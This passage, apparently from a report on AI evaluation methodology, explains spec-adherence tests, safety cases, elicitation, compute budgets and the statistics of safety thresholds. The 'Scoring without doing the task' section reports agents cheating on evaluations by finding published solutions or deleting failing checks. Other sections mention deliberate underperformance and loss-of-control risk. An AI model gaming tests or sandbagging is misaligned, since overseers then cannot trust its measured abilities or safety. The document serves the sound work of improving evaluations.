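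The researchers chose prompts to bring out a range of good and bad answers, so Anthropic's score of 0.816 reflects their selection as well as the models. It doesn't mean that the models break their rules in 18% of conversations. Google's score is even harder to interpret. In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, an essay for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, Chan points out that it is unclear whether the Sparrow rules still apply to Google DeepMind's models. The low score may show only that Google's newer models don't follow old rules that were never meant for them.

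A developer that uses its own model as the judge may miss flaws that the judge shares with the model being tested. Suppose a developer's training has left its models unable to tell encouragement from flattery. One model flatters a student and another approves the answer, which raises the score even though both are wrong. A high score for three-way consistency therefore can't certify that a model follows its specification, but a low score does show that something is wrong with the answer, the judge or the rule.

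Ahmed and colleagues also averaged the verdicts of three judges, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and got similar scores, which is some reassurance against plain favouritism. Averaging does not help when all the judges make the same mistake, as the researchers found with OpenAI's rule on imminent harm. The rule tells the model to give a disclaimer and generic advice, without detailing what the advice is for. When several models responded to an emergency by explaining how to perform CPR, the judges followed the rule's wording rather than its purpose and marked them as non-compliant. The models' low scores on that statement reflect how OpenAI drafted the rule more than how dangerous the answers were, and training a model to raise its score would have made it worse in an emergency.

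OpenAI has since published its own test. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 prompts that cover 225 clauses of the company's specification. Each prompt comes with a short note on what compliance means in that situation. To check the notes, the researchers wrote sample answers, had people label them as compliant or not, and looked for disagreements between the labels and the automatic marking. GPT-5 Thinking then graded each real answer five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and an answer passed if its median score was 6 or 7.

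GPT-4o complied on 72% of the prompts, GPT-5 Thinking on 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. GPT-5 Thinking, which scored highest, also did the grading. This doesn't prove that it favoured its own answers, and the human labels are a real improvement on SpecEval, but using an outside judge would have been an easy way to remove the doubt. The test is also limited, with fewer than three prompts per clause, most of them everyday requests rather than attempts to trick the model. Guo and Wolfe advise readers not to take the absolute scores too seriously, because the scores don't weight the prompts by importance. Each answer has a pass mark, but there is none for the model as a whole, and OpenAI has not said whether 87% is good enough.

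*How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* splits Anthropic's constitution into 205 testable statements and OpenAI's specification into 197, then uses an automated agent to put models under pressure over several turns of conversation. On Anthropic's document, the violation rate fell from 15.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.0% for Sonnet 4.6. On OpenAI's, it fell from 11.7% for GPT-4o to 3.6% for GPT-5.2. The study could not separate the effect of better training from that of the models' growing ability to recognise a test.

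GPT-4o failed 28% of OpenAI's gentle prompts, yet its violation rate in the other study was only 11.7%, even under deliberate pressure. This is probably because the two studies counted different things. An answer that scores 5 out of 7 because of its dull tone fails OpenAI's test but would hardly count as a violation in an audit. A requirement such as "at least 95% adherence to the published specification" would therefore mean very little unless it also defined the prompts, the judge and what counts as a failure.

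Splitting a document into statements also hides the conflicts between them. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, generated more than 300,000 queries that forced models to trade off one principle against another. They found thousands of cases in which a specification contradicted itself or allowed more than one reading. When two rules conflict, a model that obeys one will fail the test for the other, however it is trained.

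### Promises without a test

A developer can also publish a promise without ever publishing a test for it. Chan found that it can be unclear whether the behaviours in a specification have corresponding evaluations. For example, OpenAI's specification covers acting within an agreed scope of autonomy, which includes stopping to ask for clarification or approval. OpenAI published a report, known as a system card, alongside its coding model GPT-5.3 Codex. The card discusses how OpenAI confines the model and keeps it from destroying data, but it doesn't clearly include an evaluation of whether the model stops to ask when it should.

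OpenAI's published test suite leaves out settings in which models act as agents, so it does not fill this gap. Guo and Wolfe write that the company measures behaviour in those settings internally, which may well be true, but outsiders cannot check it.

Chan's remedy is for the system card to give, for each behaviour in the specification, either a test result or the reason there isn't one. Readers could then easily see the gaps. As Chan acknowledges, having to report on every promise might also encourage developers to make their promises vague or to drop the ones that are hard for their models to meet. A regulator could reduce that incentive by requiring certain promises, though so far publishing a specification at all has been mostly voluntary.

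### Safety cases

Even with good tests, someone has to argue that the results show the requirement is met. A safety case is a written argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, made through a structured set of claims, each with its evidence. Operators of railways and nuclear plants have long had to write them. The author of a safety case has to spell out steps in the reasoning that a list of scores leaves out.

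An early example for foundation models is *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), by Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, which deals with cyberattacks. It is an "inability" case, whose top claim is that the model lacks capabilities that would pose an unacceptable cyber risk. To support this claim, the developer lists the ways someone could use the model to cause serious damage, derives proxy tasks from each, describes the test conditions, and reports the results. If the model fails a proxy task, that counts as evidence against one route to harm. The case is in effect a series of rule-out tests, and it fails if the list misses a route or if a proxy task is harder than the attack it represents.

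After the hacking incidents of 2026, the developers involved could hardly make this argument about their models. Other researchers had already turned to arguments about safeguards. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), by Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, describes how a developer could hire people to attack its safeguards, measure how much effort it takes to get past them, and use that figure to estimate how many would-be attackers would give up. This approach depends on assumptions about how persistent attackers are, which are harder to test than a model's knowledge but are written down, so others can dispute them.

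Practice has moved more slowly than the templates. In September 2026, amid much discussion of having outside evaluators assess safety cases, the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra warned in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that this was the wrong order, because companies generally don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or refute. The problem is worst for loss of control, the risk that a model acts against the people in charge of it. There is no settled way to measure whether a model might try, and a good score on an alignment benchmark may show only that training taught the model to do well on such benchmarks. For biological harm, a developer can at least say what an uplift study would have to find for it to withdraw its claim, but there is probably no agreed equivalent for loss of control yet.

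## How must a test be run for its result to count?

A safety case depends on test results, and those results depend on how the tester ran the test. Testers record their choices in a protocol, ideally before they see any scores. Without one, two honest testers could apply the same specification and report very different numbers, because one gave the model a day's worth of computation and the other gave it a single short reply. A protocol has to settle at least these points:

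| Setting | How it can change the score |
|---|---|
| Model version and host | A company that hosts a model may compress it or limit how much text it can take in, which can make it less able |
| Safeguards on or off | A refusal counts as a failure, so a model that knows the answer can look ignorant |
| Prompts | The model may misread an unclear instruction or answer in a format that the marking software rejects |
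| Tools | A model that can run code can check its own work, and one with internet access may find the answers |
| Computation | The model may run out before it finishes |
| Number of attempts | Ten tries give more chances of success than one |
| Scoring | A lenient marker passes answers that a strict one fails |
| Stopping rule | The run may end at a time limit, at the first correct answer, or when the model gives up |

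A test result can depend heavily on how many attempts the model gets and how many must succeed. Suppose a model succeeds at a task with probability *p* = 0.2 on each independent attempt. Its average score is 20%. The chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, called pass@*k*, is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, or 89% for ten attempts. If the tester instead requires more than half of the ten to succeed, the model has less than a 1% chance of passing. All three figures are correct. Pass@10 is the right one for assessing the risk from a hacker, who can see at once which attempt got in. It is less suitable for a novice in a laboratory, who might need months to find out which of ten recipes works.

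### Two official guides

The US standards agency, NIST, published its guide first. Its testing centre, then called CAISI, released a draft, NIST AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026. According to NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft draws on CAISI's experience of testing models with leading American developers and is voluntary. Comments closed on 31 March. The guide still seems to be a draft, since the international network's guidance linked to the draft version in July and NIST's list of the centre's news showed no final version as of early December.

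AI 800-2 divides testing into three stages: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. The network's July guidance builds on it and covers the first two stages.

In the first stage, once evaluators have stated their objective, NAAIMES asks them to measure each skill separately. They then survey existing benchmarks, read some of the questions, and check that there are enough of them at the right difficulty. A human baseline helps because a score of 10% could be poor or excellent, depending on how well people do. The guidance doesn't cover how to build a new test, so it offers little help to evaluators whose requirement matches no existing benchmark.

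In the second stage, the evaluator designs the protocol, tries to elicit the model's best performance, writes the code and runs the test. NAAIMES recommends starting with small runs to catch bugs. The evaluator should keep full logs of the model's inputs and outputs, and record the model version, the host and the exact version of the test code. Comparing early results with the developer's is also useful, since a large gap may mean the host is serving a degraded copy of the model. CAISI used the developer's reported results as well as its own tests when it assessed GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download.

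Apart from asking for a margin of error, NAAIMES leaves out the third stage, which the American draft, AI 800-2, includes. NIST covers the statistical models behind such margins in a separate document, AI 800-3. The American draft also covers AI agents, which the network leaves largely to other guides. Both the draft and the network's guidance are limited to automated tests. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) asked NIST to recognise behavioural safety as a separate area and to address tests used for certification. These requests are reasonable, because a protocol good enough for comparing products may not be good enough for certifying one.

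Neither guide can remove the problem of cost. NAAIMES leaves open which of its recommendations an evaluator with little money should prioritize, and whether cheaper versions of a test are acceptable.

### Drawing out what a model can do

A model that fails a task scores zero whether it lacked the ability, refused, misunderstood the instructions or had no way to check its work. A tester who wants to rule out a dangerous ability therefore has to try hard to bring it out, which is called elicitation.

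AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists several techniques for improving a model's performance in a test. Testers can write prompts that make the model plan or break the task into parts, give it tools such as a command line, or have it produce many answers and pick the best. They can also put the model inside a scaffold, software that guides it through repeated rounds of work and revision, or have several copies of it criticise one another. AISI cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation would have. If that is right, testing a new model without these techniques may give a result closer to an older model's ability.

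Elicitation can also produce a score that is too high. Suppose a tester tries fifty prompts on the same 20 questions, and the model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly whichever prompt is used. The best of the fifty prompts will probably score 75% or more by luck alone, so a tester who reports only that score will probably overstate the model's ability.

The remedy is to tune on some questions and report results on others. NAAIMES calls failing to do this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests using two to five questions for first experiments and 70–80% of the questions for tuning, and keeping the remaining 20–30% unseen for the final result. On a test of 100 questions, that leaves 20 to 30 for the final result, so each is worth between three and five percentage points. NAAIMES describes the percentages as a rule of thumb, and a tester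 with thousands of questions can keep back a larger share.

If a tool crashes during the final run, the tester can fix it and repeat the task, because the crash had nothing to do with the model's ability. But the tester should not rewrite the prompt after reading the model's wrong answers, because that would turn the final questions into more tuning data.

How hard testers should try to draw out a model's capabilities depends on who might misuse it. AISI points out that malicious users differ in technical skill, knowledge of the subject and how much computation they can use. A protocol for the lone novice of the biological example might allow ordinary chat and a modest budget, while one for a criminal group should include custom software and long runs. The European Commission's code requires signatories to at least match the elicitation abilities of the misusers in their risk scenarios, but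 it doesn't specify how able those people are. It is far more specific about outsiders who might attack a developer's security, describing them as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. A similar profile for each kind of misuser would make it much easier to judge whether testers had tried hard enough.

### More computation, higher scores

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured how much the computation allowed during a test affects the score. They counted computation in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. They tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks in software engineering, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge.

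Each attempt could use between 5 and 30 million tokens, ten to a thousand times the usual allowance. When the record of its work grew too long, the model summarised the earlier part and carried on. It could submit up to 999 answers, but the run ended if a separate judging model found that three in a row meant the same thing. The model received a score for each answer in one condition, and only confirmation that the answer had been saved in the other. The researchers, from UK AISI, added existing data from two of the institute's hacking tests.

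In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the software benchmarks by about 25%. Models solved around 8% of AISI's shorter hacking tasks only when they had at least 10 million tokens. In a longer test, a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, no model finished with less than 30 million. But on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within the usual budget.

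AISI also estimated "time horizons", the length of task a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. For the strongest models, the horizon on hacking tasks was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million. A developer with an eight-hour threshold would have cleared such a model on the smaller budget and stopped it on the larger one. The 14-hour figure is probably an extrapolation, since AISI had earlier put the longest task in the set at 12 hours, but an estimate several hours lower would still have crossed the threshold.

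AISI found that the number of tokens a task requires grows roughly in proportion to human working time raised to a power between 0.7 and 1, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and those are often the ones that matter most for safety. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, the result is only a lower bound on what the model can do. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that, for seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, each tenfold increase in computation brought a roughly similar gain, with no sign of levelling off.

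In the hacking tests, the model learned whether it had succeeded, which limits how far these results apply. This feedback is realistic for hacking, because an intruder can usually tell whether an attack has worked. But someone growing a virus may wait weeks to find out, so giving the model this feedback in a biology test could overstate how much it would help a novice. McFadyen and colleagues ran their main benchmarks with and without this feedback, and a protocol for biological risk should probably do the same.

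### Questions the model has already seen

A score can also be too high because the model was trained on the test questions, which is called training contamination. This can happen by accident, because public benchmarks circulate online, where developers collect much of their training data. A model that has memorised the answers may do well on the test without being able to solve new problems of the same kind. Some test authors put a "canary string", a distinctive piece of text, into their files so that developers can find the files and remove them before training. This works only if developers search for the string and anyone who copied the questions copied it too.

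A more reliable method is to keep the questions secret. NIST started a programme to do this in July 2026. NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026) describes it as a sequestered testbed. Developers volunteer their models, and NIST tests them on data the developers cannot see and scores them all the same way. Researchers can also contribute new datasets, and in return NIST shows them how leading models perform on their data, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

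The programme's first tests cover models that handle images as well as text, in quantum science, genomics and video for public safety. None of these tests measures the dangers named in the companies' safety frameworks. NIST warned that early results come from a small number of tasks and should not be taken to predict performance in general, and that publishing a result does not amount to approving a product. Safety testers could still borrow the programme's method, since a secret set of virology or hacking questions would work in the same way. However, keeping the questions secret prevents outsiders from checking them for mistakes.

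### Checking the graders

Testers often use another language model to grade answers that are too long to compare with an answer key, as OpenAI did with its model specification. NAAIMES says testers should check such a grader against human judgements on a representative sample. They can also use several graders and measure how often the graders agree.

A grader's rate of agreement with people can be misleading. If people judge 95 of 100 answers harmless and five dangerous, a grader that calls every answer harmless agrees with them 95% of the time but misses all five dangerous answers. The check should therefore include enough dangerous answers and report separately how many of them the grader missed.

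Human labels can also correct a biased score. Suppose a grader passes 80% of 1,000 answers. People mark a random 100 of them and pass 74, where the grader passed 80. Subtracting the difference of six percentage points from the grader's overall score gives a better estimate of 74% for the whole set. Prediction-powered inference, a statistical method that NAAIMES mentions, is based on this idea. Its margin of error reflects both samples, and it needs far less human marking than grading every answer by hand.

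NAAIMES also warns that deciding to automate a test can lead testers to measure properties that a machine can score easily, even if the requirement is about other properties.

### Scoring without doing the task

Agents create a further problem because they can act on the test environment. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman, late 2025) reports what CAISI found when it searched its old test records for cheating. The paper defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the tester built it, in a way that undermines the measurement. A model can meet this definition without intending to cheat.

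In "solution contamination", an agent finds information during the test that gives away the answer, for example by looking up a published solution online. Unlike training contamination, this can happen even if the test is newer than the model. In "grader gaming", the agent satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the intended work. For example, an agent might be asked to fix a fault in a program but be scored only on whether the program passes certain checks. Some models passed by removing the failing check.

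Successful cheating was rare on most of the benchmarks. It occurred in at least 0.3% of the records on one set of hacking challenges and about the same share on a software benchmark. On another hacking benchmark, where agents were supposed to exploit a specific known weakness, it occurred in at least 4.8% of the records, because some agents produced the required effect by cruder means. CAISI found that unsuccessful attempts were much more common. The models in these records date from 2025 or earlier, and Hamin and Edelman expected more capable models to find new ways to cheat.

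CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* describes how it used language models to search for cheating because it had too many records for people to read. CAISI gave the models a list of known forms of cheating for each benchmark, examples of what did and didn't count, and a category for anything else. People then confirmed each successful case. The reported cheating rates are lower bounds because the search may have missed some cases.

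Hamin and Edelman recommend closing loopholes, telling the model clearly what it may not do, and agreeing on the same permissions for everyone who uses a benchmark. Testers can also cut off internet access where the task doesn't need it and run the agent in a sandbox, an environment isolated from other systems. The hacking incidents during tests in 2026 showed that these measures protect other systems as well as the score.

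Cheating on a test for dangerous ability usually makes the model look more capable than it is, so the result overstates the danger, but cheating on a test of behaviour may make the model look safer than it is.

### The European quality rule

The EU's code of practice turns much of this advice into a commitment. It requires internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, as well as elicitation that is at least "state of the art". The code defines this as the forefront of research and technology, beyond what developers already accept as best practice. The table lists the main kinds of evidence the code suggests for the first three requirements and the methods it suggests for elicitation.

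| Requirement | What the code suggests |
|---|---|
| Internal validity | Large enough samples; measures of statistical significance and power; keeping test data out of training; repeated runs under different conditions; close inspection of the model's outputs; blind marking or a report of how far human markers agree |
| External validity | A record of the test environment, how it differs from the real world and how varied it is |
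| Reproducibility | Peer review or a successful repeat by outsiders; giving the AI Office enough data, code and documentation; public interfaces, standards and tools |
| State-of-the-art elicitation | Adapting computation, scaffolds and tools; further training; better prompts |

These are examples, so a developer can make its case with other evidence. The list for internal validity is long and fairly demanding. The list for external validity is much weaker, because a developer can document how its test differs from real use without showing that the difference is harmless. For a biological test, a developer might provide stronger evidence by comparing quiz scores with the results of an uplift study.

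The suggestions for reproducibility have a gap of their own. Outsiders can easily repeat a test through a model's public interface, but the public version normally has its safeguards on. To measure dangerous ability, testers often need the version with the fewest safeguards, which the code says evaluation teams should get where appropriate. Usually only the developer and a few invited testers can use that version, so the results that matter most for safety are among the hardest to repeat. (The code has separate rules for independent external evaluators.)

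The code's rules on elicitation require developers to minimise the risk that a model deliberately underperforms, which better prompts alone may not do, and to test the model with the tools and software its users are likely to have. These rules get stricter as methods improve, so a budget of 1 million tokens for a hacking test may once have been acceptable but would be hard to defend after McFadyen and colleagues' results.

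Under the code, evaluation teams also need enough computation for long and repeated runs, and enough time. The code gives at least 20 working days as appropriate for most risks and methods. These conditions apply to the full assessment before release and to later reassessments. Between these assessments, developers also run lighter tests at points they choose in advance, such as after a certain amount of training. Those tests don't have to meet the quality rule.

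### One protocol for all, or one for each model?

To find out which of two models is more dangerous, testers need to test both in the same way. But a set-up that suits one model may handicap the other, so finding out how dangerous a model can become requires fitting the prompts, tools and budget to it. NAAIMES proposes keeping the scoring identical in every case and letting the rest of the protocol depend on the purpose. This works well for a single study, but a safety threshold often has to serve both purposes.

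UK AISI limited models to 2.5 million tokens in its own tests so that it could compare results over time, while acknowledging that the limit reduced their performance. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* reports AISI's explanation that success rates without the limit were too high to calculate time horizons. When AISI later estimated horizons at 50 million tokens, the trend among models from the past year was about 60% steeper than at 2.5 million, so the lower limit had made progress look slower.

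McFadyen and colleagues propose testing every model over the same wide range of budgets and reporting how its score changes across that range. Readers could then compare models at any budget and see whether scores were still rising at the largest one. AISI now tests at several budgets and is trying to predict results at large budgets from runs at smaller ones. Such predictions would help smaller evaluators, because the largest runs can be very long. In one software test that AISI cites, a model used up to a billion tokens.

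Even with a curve, a regulator still has to decide which point on it the threshold applies to. If it chose one budget for everyone, developers would know what budget to test at, but the figure would become too low as computation got cheaper. If it asked each developer for its best effort, as the EU code does, developers that tried less hard would report lower scores and look safer, which would give them a reason to test less thoroughly. The regulator could reduce this incentive by requiring each developer to run a shared protocol first and then report how much its own elicitation raised the score. If most developers gained 25% and one gained nothing, the regulator would know to examine that developer's testing.

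## How much does a pass prove statistically?

Even a well-run test only estimates a risk. It covers a sample of questions, attempts or people, and another sample could have given a different score, so a model that scores just under the limit may have passed by chance. A cautious decision rule therefore compares the limit with the highest risk that is plausible given the data.

Statisticians express this with a confidence interval, a range calculated so that it would contain the true value in, say, 95% of repeated tests. Let *U* be the upper end of that range, *m* a safety margin and *T* the threshold. The model passes only if

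*U* + *m* < *T*

The model fails if the lower end of the interval is above *T*. A result that meets neither the pass nor the fail condition is inconclusive, and the specification's default applies. The interval accounts only for chance, so the margin has to cover other sources of error, such as weak elicitation or differences between the test and real use.

Some unsafe models will still pass. If a model's true risk is exactly at the threshold and there is no margin, a 95% upper limit will wrongly fall below the threshold about one time in 20. A developer that tests five versions at that risk level and releases the first to pass has about a 23% chance of a false pass, so readers need to know how many tests it ran.

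### No failures in 300 trials

Suppose a tester sends a model 300 independent harmful requests and it refuses them all. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup>, which is 5% when *p* is about 1%. The upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is therefore about 1%. After *n* trials with no failures, the limit is roughly 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand stressed in 1983 that seeing no events does not show that the risk is zero. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) describes their discussion as seminal.

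The clean record can't rule out a 1% failure rate, which would mean about 10,000 failures in a million similar requests. To lower the upper limit on the failure rate to 1 in 100,000, the tester would need about 300,000 trials without a failure.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examines how much a clean record should change a tester's beliefs. If a tester thinks a model is equally likely to have a harm rate of 1% or 0.5%, then 520 clean prompts, the size of the public test AdvBench, reduce the probability of the higher rate from 50% to about 7%. If the two possible rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the same record reduces the probability of the higher rate only to about 44%. Kaur, who works at a security vendor's laboratory, concludes that current benchmarks are adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic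 ones.

These calculations assume that the trials are independent. Many safety tests take a single answer to each prompt, although a model may refuse a request once and comply the next time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that testing each prompt once misclassified 7.6% of prompts. Collecting more answers per prompt helps, but *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) argues that even hundreds are probably too few to fully understand a model's tendency to misbehave.

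Clean records are harder still to interpret when the harm takes several steps. Developers often test an agent by starting it at each step separately, because complete successes are rare. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a four-step task in which the agent fails all ten attempts at each step. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, this record is enough to show, with 97.5% confidence, that the chance of it completing the whole task stays below 1% over 169 attempts in real use. If the agent keeps its progress, the record covers only 10 attempts. An intruder who has stolen a password usually still has it after the next step fails, so many hacking tasks are probably closer to the second case.

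### Uplift studies that find no difference

Imagine an uplift study with 60 people in each group, in which 15% succeed without the model and 17% succeed with it. The difference is 2 percentage points, and its standard error, the usual measure of how much an estimate varies by chance, is

√(0.15 × 0.85/60 + 0.17 × 0.83/60) ≈ 0.067

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about −11 to +15 points. If the threshold is an uplift of 10 points, the model has not passed, even though the study found "no significant difference".

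With about 160 people per group and the same success rates, the upper limit would fall to 10 points. But results vary between studies, so if the true difference is 2 points, a new study of that size would have only a roughly even chance of ruling out a 10-point uplift. An 80% chance would require about 330 people per group, and a 95% chance about 545.

The Active Site trial of 153 novices had a similar problem. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report that 4 of 77 people with language models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of 76 who had only the internet. The ratio of the success rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Under the invented specification described earlier, this isn't a pass, because the upper limit of 2.62 is below the threshold of a tripling but above the doubling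 at which the developer acts. The upper limit for the absolute difference is about 7 percentage points, however, so the same trial would pass a 10-point threshold. Testers should therefore choose between a ratio and a difference before they see the data.

Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, which would have given them a 90% chance of detecting the effect. The tasks proved much harder than expected. At the success rate they saw in the internet group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They say the trial was underpowered, meaning too small to detect effects of the size that mattered.

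Amazon's method puts the burden of proof on showing material uplift rather than on ruling it out. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) had criticised one developer's framework for not defining "material uplift". *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) defines it. Experts rated attack plans that non-experts had written with or without a model. Uplift counted as material only if the difference was statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons and was at least 10% of the rating scale. It also had to appear both when people wrote plans from scratch and when they revised existing ones.

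These conditions protect against false alarms, but they also mean that an inconclusive result counts as no material uplift. With 35 to 49 people in each group, inconclusive results are quite likely. Only the radiological plans met the definition. The model improved some operational parts of existing chemical weapons plans, but this did not count as material uplift. Amazon added safeguards against radiological misuse and reported that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when retested, which is a weaker result than showing that the remaining uplift is small.

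In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) argue that missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm, so uplift studies should have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that matters for safety. For results that are not significant, they recommend an equivalence test, which checks whether the whole range of plausible effects lies within limits fixed beforehand. The decision rule above applies the same idea to the upper limit.

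*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets a stricter standard for announcing a new effect. If there were no effect, the chance of getting data at least as extreme must be no more than 0.5%, instead of the usual 5%. This is sensible for scientific discoveries, but it makes passing easier if a developer treats "no significant effect" as a pass. If passing depends on the upper limit of the confidence interval, demanding more confidence widens the interval and makes passing harder, as it should.

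Large studies are expensive, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, accepts that evaluators may have to limit their sample sizes for practical reasons. Small studies can still be informative, for instance by revealing a large uplift, but they can rarely show that a model is safe.

### Related questions count for less

A thousand questions provide less evidence if many of them test the same thing. A model that misreads a passage, for example, may get all the questions about it wrong. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured this effect with Anthropic's models on DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage. Accounting for the grouping made the standard error 3.05 times as large. Because the standard error shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, DROP's 9,622 questions provided about as much evidence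 as 1,000 independent ones.

A common approximation for the effective sample size is *n*/(1 + (*g* − 1)*r*), where *g* is the number of items in each group and *r* is the correlation between results within a group. Suppose the 300 refusals came from 30 scenarios, each worded ten ways. If the correlation is 0.5, they are equivalent to about 55 independent trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1% to about 5.5%. If all ten wordings always get the same response, the effective sample size is 30 and the limit is about 10%.

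When a language model grades the answers, the choice of grader and the wording of its instructions can also introduce errors that affect every score, so adding questions doesn't average them away. In the safety and ideology examples of *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), the usual standard errors were 53–70% smaller than the corrected ones, so the corrected error bars were two to three times as wide.

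### One test or all similar questions?

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026) separates two quantities that testers often report as one. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is its performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set.

Suppose a virology test has 100 questions, and a model passes by scoring below 35%. One model answers the same 30 questions correctly every time. Its benchmark accuracy is 30%, with no uncertainty, so it passes. But if the 100 questions are a sample from a much larger set, its generalized accuracy could plausibly be from 21% to 39%, and the result is inconclusive. Someone planning an attack won't be limited to the test's 100 questions, so a safety requirement usually needs an estimate of generalized accuracy.

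Rerunning the same questions removes only part of this uncertainty. In an example from Miller, where question difficulty is spread evenly, repetition can remove at most two-thirds of the variance. The rest comes from the choice of questions.

AI 800-3 demonstrates a method called a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM), which estimates the ability of each AI model and the difficulty of each question together. In its simplest form,

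log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *a* − *d*

where *p* is the chance of a correct answer, *a* is the model's ability and *d* is the question's difficulty. If the two are equal, the chance is 50%. If ability is higher by 1, the chance is 73%. The method treats the difficulties as random draws from a wider population, usually one shaped like a bell curve, which lets it estimate performance on questions that the test left out.

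Keller and colleagues applied a generalized linear mixed model (GLMM) to 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning), and Global-MMLU Lite (several languages). According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, the GLMM gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to simple averages, but with narrower intervals. Two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so one can be reliably better at the test when there is no clear evidence that it is better at the subject.

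The analysis also found different kinds of variation behind equal averages. In one comparison, the models scored roughly 83% on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about reading tables and the other about logical fallacies. They were less consistent when answering the same fallacy question repeatedly, while their performance varied more from one question to another on the tables task. On GPQA-Diamond, the difficulty labels that question writers assigned were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models. A developer that treats success on "expert" questions as a warning sign should check that those questions are harder for models.

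A narrower interval makes it easier to pass under the decision rule, so the extra assumptions of a GLMM need checking. NIST says the method provides some ways to check them. No calculation can show that the test questions resemble those a real attacker would ask, because they are not a random sample of such questions.

For AI agents, the software around the model, called the scaffold, is another source of variation. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) fitted a mixed-effects model to nearly 30,000 results from 54 AI models, 13 scaffolds and nine benchmarks. Its analysis allows for a scaffold suiting one AI model better than another, which can change their ranking even if their average abilities stay the same. Adding more tasks wouldn't reveal this effect if every AI model ran in the same scaffold.

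### Does the model do the same thing twice?

An average success rate also doesn't show whether a model fails on the same tasks every time. Two agents could each average 80% on 100 tasks, one by always completing the same 80 and failing the other 20, and the other by having an 80% chance on every task. A developer could keep the first agent away from the tasks it fails, but would not know when to distrust the second. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) makes this argument and asks NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement instead of an optional setting.

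*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures consistency as the average of (2*p* − 1)<sup>2</sup> over all tasks, where *p* is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a task. The first agent above scores 1 and the second scores 0.36. A task the agent succeeds at half the time scores 0.

Researchers ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic five times on each task in two benchmarks, one for general assistants and one for customer service. All the models had low consistency, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved only slightly, while accuracy rose much more. Overall reliability also covers robustness and how well an agent predicts its own failures. Results could differ in other settings, because the study used one scaffold per benchmark and the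 customer service test had only 26 tasks after the researchers excluded those with errors.

Five runs can show that an agent is inconsistent, but not that it is dependable. An agent with a 90% chance of success on a task will pass all five runs 59% of the time and look consistent. The problem is worse for safeguards, because users can ask again. By the pass@*k* formula, someone who asks 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer from a model that refuses 95% of the time.

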